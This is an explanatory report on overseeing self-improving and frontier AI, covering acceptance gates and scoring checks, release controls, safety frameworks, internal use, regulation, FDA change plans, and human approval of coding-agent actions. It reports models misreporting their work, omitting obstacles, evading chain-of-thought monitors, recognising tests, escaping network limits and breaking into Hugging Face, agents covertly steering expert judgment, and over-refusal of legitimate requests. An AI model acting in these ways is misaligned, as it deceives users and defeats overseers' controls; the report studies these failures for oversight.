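Someone has to define which changes count as unusual. Ganesan's gate holds back any improvement larger than 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 until a person reviews it, which makes sense because a sudden leap may mean that the test is broken. The gate would not have caught the sixth reminder in HarnessX, which looked like the five before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing an agent periodically on a fixed set of tasks and starting a review if any category gets worse. That rule would have alerted someone when compliance slipped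 to 94.7%, one round before the big fall.

A reviewer can still adopt the system's reasoning too readily, as Conitzer fears. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) describes a review process designed to make this less likely. Eight experts examined the evidence on four proposed changes to an agent's improvement rules, and each had to state which direction they would choose before seeing the system's proposal.

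### Replacing the person with more software

Ganesan's Infinity Machine normally requires a person to approve any test that an agent has written. In its autonomous mode, an agent picks a research problem and writes the program that will score solutions, and three automated checks take the place of human approval:

- Software that the agents can't modify runs the scoring program on examples with known answers.
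- Another agent tries to find invalid solutions that the program would accept.
- After the search, an agent that has never seen the scoring program checks the best solution independently.

The checks were useful. In the first of three autonomous runs, they rejected a task because the record it was meant to beat was out of date. In the second run, the agents looked for a smaller sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 31 numbers in order. The smallest known network used 180 comparisons. But the agent had entered the scoring range backwards, so that network scored 0.455 and one with 179 comparisons would have scored only 0.364. The software would have treated the record-breaking network as worse and left it out of the final report.

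None of the checks caught the mistake, because they tested whether the program accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave better networks higher scores. No agent found a valid network of 179, so the error did no damage. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on a chip-design task, but cancelled that run before any agent started work. An extra automated check that a better example scores higher would have caught both errors, but somebody first had to realise that this check was missing.

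The Infinity Machine tried to improve itself by writing advice based on its past runs. The advice increased its score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and made no difference on another. The new version cost 2.02 times as much to run, which exceeded the limit of 1.5, so the gate rejected it. The gate applied the limit correctly but could not assess whether 1.5 was the right limit. Ganesan calls the trade-off between score and cost a policy question for a person. Several of the project's successes also depended on changes that Ganesan made by hand, so the system had not yet shown that it could improve itself.

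### From small systems to frontier developers

Losses accumulate in the same way for any developer, and the reasons for keeping tests out of an agent's reach also apply to all of them. The measured rates are much less likely to apply to other systems, because ZayxShawn used models with at most 3 billion parameters and most of the other experiments changed only prompts, rules or scaffolds. A more capable model might propose fewer harmful edits, but it might also be better at finding weaknesses in the gate.

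Tayebati and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent does not try to get around the gate. A frontier developer can't safely assume this, because OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure in July. Marking a file as read-only may therefore not be enough to protect it.

Frontier developers can afford far more testing than a university laboratory, and they can check a code change by rerunning old cases, much as the small systems do. Changes to weights are harder to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises against letting production systems modify their own weights, but Keeta's model already learns from its own attempts. Each new version of that model is much easier to check because the model has a narrow job. A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to list every ability and safeguard that the next version must preserve.

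Training a frontier model also takes far longer than replaying five conversations, so a developer can't try dozens of versions and keep the best. A check at the end of training can still keep a bad model out of use, but by then the developer has paid for the training run and has a strong reason to pass the model.

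## What do limits on release achieve?

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already paid to develop. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, which was then on sale, and handled complex jobs with less "laziness". But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on with a task without checking, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways.

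Withholding a model is the bluntest deployment control. Developers also use four milder ones, often in combination.

| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Restricted access:** only chosen organisations get the model | Misuse by strangers | Misuse or carelessness inside those organisations |
| **Routing:** software sends risky requests to a weaker model | Dangerous answers to ordinary users | Requests that the software misjudges |
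| **Permission limits:** an agent can't reach certain files, websites or tools | Harmful actions, whether a user or the model causes them | Gaps in the barrier |
| **Staged release:** some users get the model before others | Attacks on flaws that the first users have had time to fix | Flaws that remain when everyone else gets access |
| **Withholding:** nobody outside the company gets the model | All use by outsiders | All use by the developer |

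### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Cost was another reason to hold the model back. *AI 162: Visions of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, quotes a commentator who pointed out that Mythos was very expensive to run and that Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper before any general release.

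A restriction like this gives defenders a head start, which is useful only if they repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI concluded in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The danger was therefore real enough to justify some delay, but it is much harder to establish whether the delay prevented any attacks. Even a count of repaired flaws would not settle this, because attackers might never have found those flaws.

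The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Safeguards like these depend on a classifier, a separate program that estimates whether a request is dangerous.

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will stop 99 attacks and flag 9,999 innocent requests, about a hundred for every attack. If the system refused every flagged request, thousands of people would get no answer. If it routes those requests to a weaker model instead, they get an answer that is good enough for many tasks, so the developer can use a stricter classifier.

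The same classifier does much worse against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − 0.99^n

which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A developer therefore also has to notice repeated attempts and suspend the accounts behind them.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Fable's users complained it was too quick to refuse legitimate requests, and that Anthropic released an update in September meant to address this. The complaints are good evidence of the safeguards' burden on legitimate users. To weigh that burden against the benefit, outsiders would need to know how many attackers the safeguards stopped and how many got through.

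### OpenAI's three Astra models

OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" hacking ability, so on 7 August it expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company confirmed the "Critical" rating when it released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

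OpenAI initially limited Astra's most powerful hacking features to trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that it also began with businesses, to give them time to fix their own vulnerabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that, for other users, the safeguards might mistake ordinary work for misuse or unauthorised behaviour, and could slow or stop long tasks unrelated to security.

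GPT-6.1 Astra failed for a different reason. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool from people who would misuse it, but it wouldn't have helped a trusted customer whose agent went beyond its task and then misreported what it had done. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* describes the model as apparently more deceptive than GPT-6. Tighter permissions could have prevented some of the unauthorized actions, but not the false reports.

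The halt kept that model away from the public, the clearest effect of any of these controls, but the effect did not last long. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6, and on 17 November, 50 days after the halt, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next Astra model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

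OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because it misreported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse in a related way than the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 may still be a great improvement on 6.1, and leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result. But customers can't tell how much the halt raised the standard without a comparison of 6.1 and 6.2 on the same tests.

### Anthropic's pause

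In mid-August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The release pause is separate from the delay to the next model's pretraining. Scripps News noted that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

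The pause has a sensible condition for ending, because better classifiers would directly reduce the risk of misuse. Anthropic can also test some of them better than it could in the spring. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. The system was meant to match or beat the combined findings of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. The company still decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough, and it loses sales every month it waits.

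Better misuse classifiers would do little to stop a model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. That risk calls for internal controls, such as the limits Anthropic had put on staff use of one frontier model.

### What happens when a model can do AI research?

The leading developers have written policies that tie certain precautions to certain capabilities. Each policy has a threshold for automating AI research, the capability most relevant to whether a model can build its successor.

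The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it has let the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running.

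At High, OpenAI must protect the model's weights more strictly against theft. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of OpenAI staff assesses the evidence and recommends a decision, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold. The rating led to closer monitoring and extra alignment checks, but the framework did not require OpenAI to withhold the model.

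Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, also has two levels. A model reaches the lower one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the higher one when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at about the same cost. Google must then make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and one of its own governance bodies decides whether it is good enough. Unusually, the 2025 revision applies this to large-scale internal use of such a model as well as to its release.

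Anthropic has changed its approach the most. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version set the first threshold for automated research at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, relies on a safety roadmap and on regular risk reports that outside reviewers examine. It separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it does alone, and an appendix covers how its commitments depend on competitors.

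Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research again before it published its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold as its models approach it, since old definitions can turn out to measure the wrong thing, but a company that wanted to avoid an unwelcome result would do the same. An outside reviewer is useful in such cases. METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

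METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is well short of the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical threshold, though the two figures use different baselines and measures. It might well count as "substantially" faster under Google's lower threshold. Companies applying their own definitions to the same model could reasonably disagree about whether any action was required.

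### The models that stay inside

Most of these controls begin only when a model reaches customers. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agent work and data generation, and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that month.

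A withheld model can also harm outsiders directly. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Limits on release could not have prevented this, because the models were already withheld. The relevant controls were limits on the agents' permissions, which failed. In September OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in the restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a public chatbot.

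The developers nevertheless set a lower standard for their own use. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in explaining the GPT-6.1 decision that development should be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar" (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The lower standard is partly reasonable, because a company knows who its employees are and can watch everything the model does, and researchers need to run a faulty model to find out what is wrong with it. The reasoning is weaker for a model that writes the company's production code, since a flaw there can affect later models and everyone who uses them.

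By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to rely on this difference permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some proposed keeping future frontier models for internal use and offering outsiders only products built for particular fields, such as science or business. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources were anonymous and the article doesn't say how many staff held each view, but both companies responded without denying that the debate was taking place.

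Keeping a model internal stops strangers from tricking it into helping with an attack and stops competitors from copying its abilities by training on its answers. But Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how its own staff use the model. The Hugging Face case supports that position, because a company that can't contain a model in a test has little reason to trust the same model with its research code.

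An internal-only policy might make the problem worse. The company would keep the full benefit of the model for building the next one, while customers, academics and rival developers would lose the chance to discover its faults. The gap between the best private model and the best public one would grow, and so would the power of the few people with access. Releasing a model that nobody can control would still be unsafe. For such a model, the staff who want to stop training have the more consistent position, unless the company can enforce a rule limiting its internal use to safety research.

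### What the law requires for internal use

California, New York and the European Union now regulate frontier developers, partly by turning the companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties. The three differ in how they treat internal use.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
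| Internal use | Large developers must publish how they manage its risks and send summaries of their assessments to the state | Duties closely modelled on California's | Covers models placed on the EU market, including risks from their development |
| Power to block a release | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

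California's law addresses internal use most directly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades the people and software overseeing it. The developer normally sends the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months. But it doesn't have to publish a separate safety report on a model until it makes that model available to others. The law also doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, however capable they are.

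Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the documents SB 53 requires restrain anyone. He points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law but treats its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as the real one. A less scrupulous company could meet the requirement with a report that reveals very little. Even so, a prosecutor can act on a false or missing statement, whereas a company can quietly abandon a voluntary promise.

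The EU has much stronger powers over a narrower set of models. It can force a model off the market, but a company that uses a model only for internal processes has generally not placed it on the market. Internal use does count if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether using a model to generate training data for a future commercial model is "essential" to that later model.

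### Who could block a model in the United States?

No American regulator currently has a general power to stop a developer from releasing a frontier model or using one internally, but officials have become involved in some releases. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who could have access.

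The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would bar developers of the most advanced systems from deploying them commercially without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Developers would only have to take part, so the department could not refuse a system just because it did badly in the tests. Officials would use what they learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then, though CyberScoop reports that the incoming Democratic majority in the House has named AI regulation as a top priority.

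Amodei goes further in his outline for a federal law, suggesting that Congress could empower the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to decide when a pause is warranted. His proposed risk assessments would cover models that developers use internally, which would close much of the gap in the state laws. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could mostly set stricter rules. A developer that follows the law would still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

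An agency with this power would need a test that developers can't prepare for too well. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned Axios in June that companies might game whatever benchmarks the rules used. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, so a good result is now weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

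## How do regulators treat products that change after approval?

Even a reliable test result applies only to the version tested, and regulators face the same problem when they approve products. If a company retrains the model inside an approved medical device, doctors may soon be using a version that no regulator has examined.

Traditionally, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally required a further submission when a device needs changing after it reaches the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This works well enough for a scanner that changes every few years, but a company whose software could improve every month would have to keep applying or leave in place faults it already knows how to fix.

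In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. A company describes the changes it plans to make in its original application, and the FDA reviews the device and the plan together. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

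### What a change plan contains

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** The company lists a limited number of specific changes and the performance it expects from each. It states how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same one. The device must keep its original intended use.
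- **A protocol for making and testing them.** The company explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
- **An assessment of their effects.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

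The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing with the original prevents the slow decline that a technical acceptance gate can permit when it compares each version only with the previous one. The FDA expects to review nearly all changes to the plan, so the company can't quietly loosen it, much as an agent can't weaken its own tests if it has no access to them.

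The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seek to seize it or get an injunction. The agency will also consider plans that let software install updates without human review, which would come close to self-modification. It suggests that companies set limits on what those updates can change.

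### An X-ray reader, change by change

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays and moves a patient up the radiologist's queue if a feeding tube seems misplaced. The software's plan allows the company to retrain the model on new data and to support more X-ray machines. Suppose the original version catches 80% of misplaced tubes, the plan sets a target of 88%, and the new data come from hospitals already using the device.

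| What the company does | What happens under the plan |
|---|---|
| Retrains the model, which now catches 88% | The company can release it |
| Retrains the model, which now catches 85% | The company records a failure and doesn't release it |
| Adds new X-ray machines and gets equivalent results | The company can release it |
| Reaches 88%, but establishes the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol | The company needs a new application |
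| Trains the model to detect a collapsed lung in the same images | The company needs a new application |

The version that catches 85% is better than the one in use, but the company can't lower the target after seeing the result. It could still apply for ordinary approval of that version. The row about a different method adapts another of the FDA's examples, a ventilator program whose maker had planned the change but could not follow its own protocol.

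In the FDA's example, the collapsed-lung detector needs a new application even though it is as accurate as the original function. The agency reviewed a plan for finding misplaced tubes, but it has not considered how the company should test for a collapsed lung or what might happen to a patient if the software missed one.

### How many devices have plans, and do they work?

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). For about 12 of the 43, the public documents left out at least one of four elements: the list of changes, the protocol, the assessment of effects or the arrangements for notifying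 users. A hospital considering one of those devices would have to ask the company what could change after the purchase.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say nobody has yet identified the barriers. One plausible barrier is that a company has to know, when it first applies, what it will want to change and how it will test the change. The study counted plans and examined companies' disclosures, so it can't show whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster.

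Fibresolve gives some idea of how a plan for updates works. The program reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, July 2026) describes a second version that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The paper compares the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 found 34 of the 83, and version 2 found 37.

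The protocol didn't require version 2 to be better. It had to meet the pass marks set for the original device, and the data had to rule out a large loss compared with version 1:

lower end of the confidence interval for (version 2 − version 1) > −10 percentage points

Version 2 found 3.6 percentage points more of the patients with the disease than version 1 did, with an interval from −1.2 to +9.1. It therefore passed, although the interval includes zero and the improvement could be luck. The allowance is generous for a program that finds only 41% of cases. The original pass mark was 30%, so a new version that really found 35% could have met both conditions if the study was large enough.

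The study is weak evidence for change plans in general because it covers only one favourable update, and staff of the company that makes Fibresolve helped write it. Using the same patients made the comparison fairer, but if the company tests many later versions on those 300 people, it will eventually pick one that happens to suit them. This also happened with the small models that revised their prompts against the same 40 maths problems.

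### Europe's rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, similarly. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count, so a system can keep learning under its original approval.

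The Act doesn't specify how precisely the provider must define those changes. A promise to retrain the model for greater accuracy might be enough, or the provider might have to name the data, the test and the pass mark, as the FDA expects. This gap matters more in Europe because providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do the first assessment themselves, and no outsider has to approve the plan.

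Providers don't have to follow these rules yet. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish compliance standards, which may settle how detailed a plan has to be.

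### Vehicle updates and named supervisors

Carmakers change their products after sale too, often by sending software over the air. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and many other countries apply, requires them to get approval for how they manage updates as well as for the vehicle. The certificate for their update management lasts at most three years. Before each update, the carmaker must determine and record whether it affects anything that the authorities approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority. If an over-the-air update fails partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

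Certifying the process suits a product that changes often, because officials don't have to predict each update. But the carmaker is the first to judge whether an update matters, just as a device maker decides whether a change fits its plan. If a company gets this wrong, the regulator may find out only after the update is in use.

U.S. financial regulators also require broker-dealers, which trade securities for themselves and their clients, to name the people responsible for supervising their automated systems, according to an article in the National Law Review. A firm can't escape liability for a malfunctioning trading algorithm by blaming the software. The article proposes the same approach for highly autonomous AI. A senior person would have the authority to pause the system and understand it well enough to know when to do so, and written procedures would specify who reviews its activity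 and when.

Naming a supervisor is easy and gives someone a strong reason to ask questions before an accident, but not the time or knowledge to answer them. The article also recommends documented human approval before a model modifies itself, which would be impractical for an agent that proposes thousands of rules. It would be more sensible for a supervisor to approve limits on how the agent may change itself and to answer for those limits, since without them she would be blamed for code she had never seen.

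### Could an agent that rewrites its scaffold have a change plan?

A change plan needs a defined purpose, foreseeable changes and a measurable standard. An agent with a narrow job can have a defined purpose and a measurable standard. If a change plan had required the telecoms agent in the HarnessX experiment to follow the company's rules 90% of the time, the agent's worst version would not have reached customers.

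Foreseeing the changes is much harder. Some hyperagents wrote themselves tools that nobody could have listed in advance. A plan could set boundaries instead. It might let the agent rewrite its prompts, memory and tools, but not its permissions, its tests or its underlying model. It might also require every version to pass the same hidden test.

To approve self-modifying AI, a regulator would have to accept a description of the permitted range of changes, where it now expects a list. The FDA's advice on automatic updates supports this approach, but its preference for a few specific changes does not. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan for changes is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

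If regulators accepted that, one careful human decision could cover hundreds of later changes. A customer's decision to adopt the product would also stay valid for longer. A customer who tested the first version wouldn't know exactly what the sixth would do, but would know what could not have changed and how well the product had to perform.

### Why the analogy fails for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to judge a change. The FDA avoids this difficulty by approving particular products. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Even within medicine, the intended use is becoming harder to define. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical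 Devices*, notes that such devices can change through their prompts, guardrails and orchestration logic as well as the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Most of these components are part of the scaffold.

New abilities are also hard to foresee. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains a bedside monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the monitor can now predict instability. The company needs a new application before it can market the device for prediction. That rule is adequate when the main risk is that doctors will rely on an unproven claim. But if a general-purpose model learns to break into computer networks, the danger exists whether or not its developer advertises the ability. A developer also could not list in a plan the unknown abilities that OpenAI's Pachocki expects from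 better pretraining.

Testing a product again after it changes is still partly workable. The discussion paper suggests testing generative AI somewhat like doctors, who qualify without being tested on every case they might meet. Innolitics lists ten areas of competence, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope and, for agents, putting human checkpoints before irreversible actions. After a change, the company could run the same tests again. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the FDA doesn't explain how companies should set pass marks for products whose outputs vary and that may change continuously. A general-purpose model would need tests in many more than ten areas, and it might detect that it was being tested.

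When a company builds a medical device on someone else's model, the supplier may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and has asked for ideas on how to detect and respond to a supplier's updates. One option is a contract that keeps the device on a fixed version. The agency also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates, but concedes they have little incentive to.

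Requirements for certified processes and named supervisors are easier to apply to general-purpose models, because they don't require anyone to define a purpose or predict a change. They are also weaker, because they specify who must check a new version without defining what counts as safe. Like the rules for devices and vehicles, they would do little about a model that a company uses only internally, unless lawmakers extended them to cover such use.

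The discussion paper is not guidance, and comments on it closed in October. Its most important question is whether the FDA should accept less certainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, strongly favours the exchange because a trial before launch tests only one frozen version. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The FDA has good reason to hesitate, since monitoring can reveal a fault only once the device is in use on patients.

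## Can monitoring and human approval catch bad behaviour while a system runs?

Closer monitoring after approval is useful only if someone notices a fault soon after it appears. With a medical device, that can mean tracking patients' results for months. An AI agent can delete a database in seconds, so the check has to come before the action or very soon after it. Either the agent waits for a person's approval before each important action, or software, often another AI model, watches the agent and blocks an action or alerts a person when something looks wrong.

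Coding agents provide the best evidence on both monitoring and human approval, because they ask for permission so often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers. A classifier now judges the riskier actions, and the agent asks the user mainly when it gets stuck. Anthropic published the data behind this decision, in which human reviewers performed badly.

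### How people answer permission requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. A better measure of human review is how many dangerous commands people stop.

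To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, whereas the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

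| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so an engineer protecting her own company's database might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. But the testers got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so the same fatigue probably affects them.

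Many users bypass approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let almost any command run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. As users gain experience, they give the agent more freedom but don't step in much more often.

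When Claude presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for single commands. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read plans and act on what they read. A plan describes in a few lines what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A single command may be a line of code whose effects she would have to look up, and it arrives while she is busy with something else.

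### Automation bias

Besides fatigue, people approve things they shouldn't because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence points against it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites a review which found that wrong advice from a machine increased incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. Someone who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong alone would get about 25 wrong with such advice. The bias affects experts as readily as novices.

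An Anthropic experiment measured how far an agent can sway expert judgment. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst made four choices between two reasonable methods, such as how to measure productivity. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

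The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. They would have reached the same rate by adopting the agent's preference for 72% of the choices and tossing a coin for the rest. Afterwards, 77% of them justified at least one choice with an argument the agent had made, but only 15% said where the argument came from.

The experiment shows that whoever configures an agent can steer the people who are supposed to supervise it. It doesn't show that the analysts decided badly, because following a good argument for a reasonable option is not a mistake. The influence on their conclusions was weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured this and 36% when it didn't, but that the effect on the overall recommendation was not statistically significant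 in the main analysis.

TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments from July 2026, with 3,132 participants, in which the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro asked people difficult questions and always let them answer that they didn't know. Far fewer people admitted ignorance when they saw an AI suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

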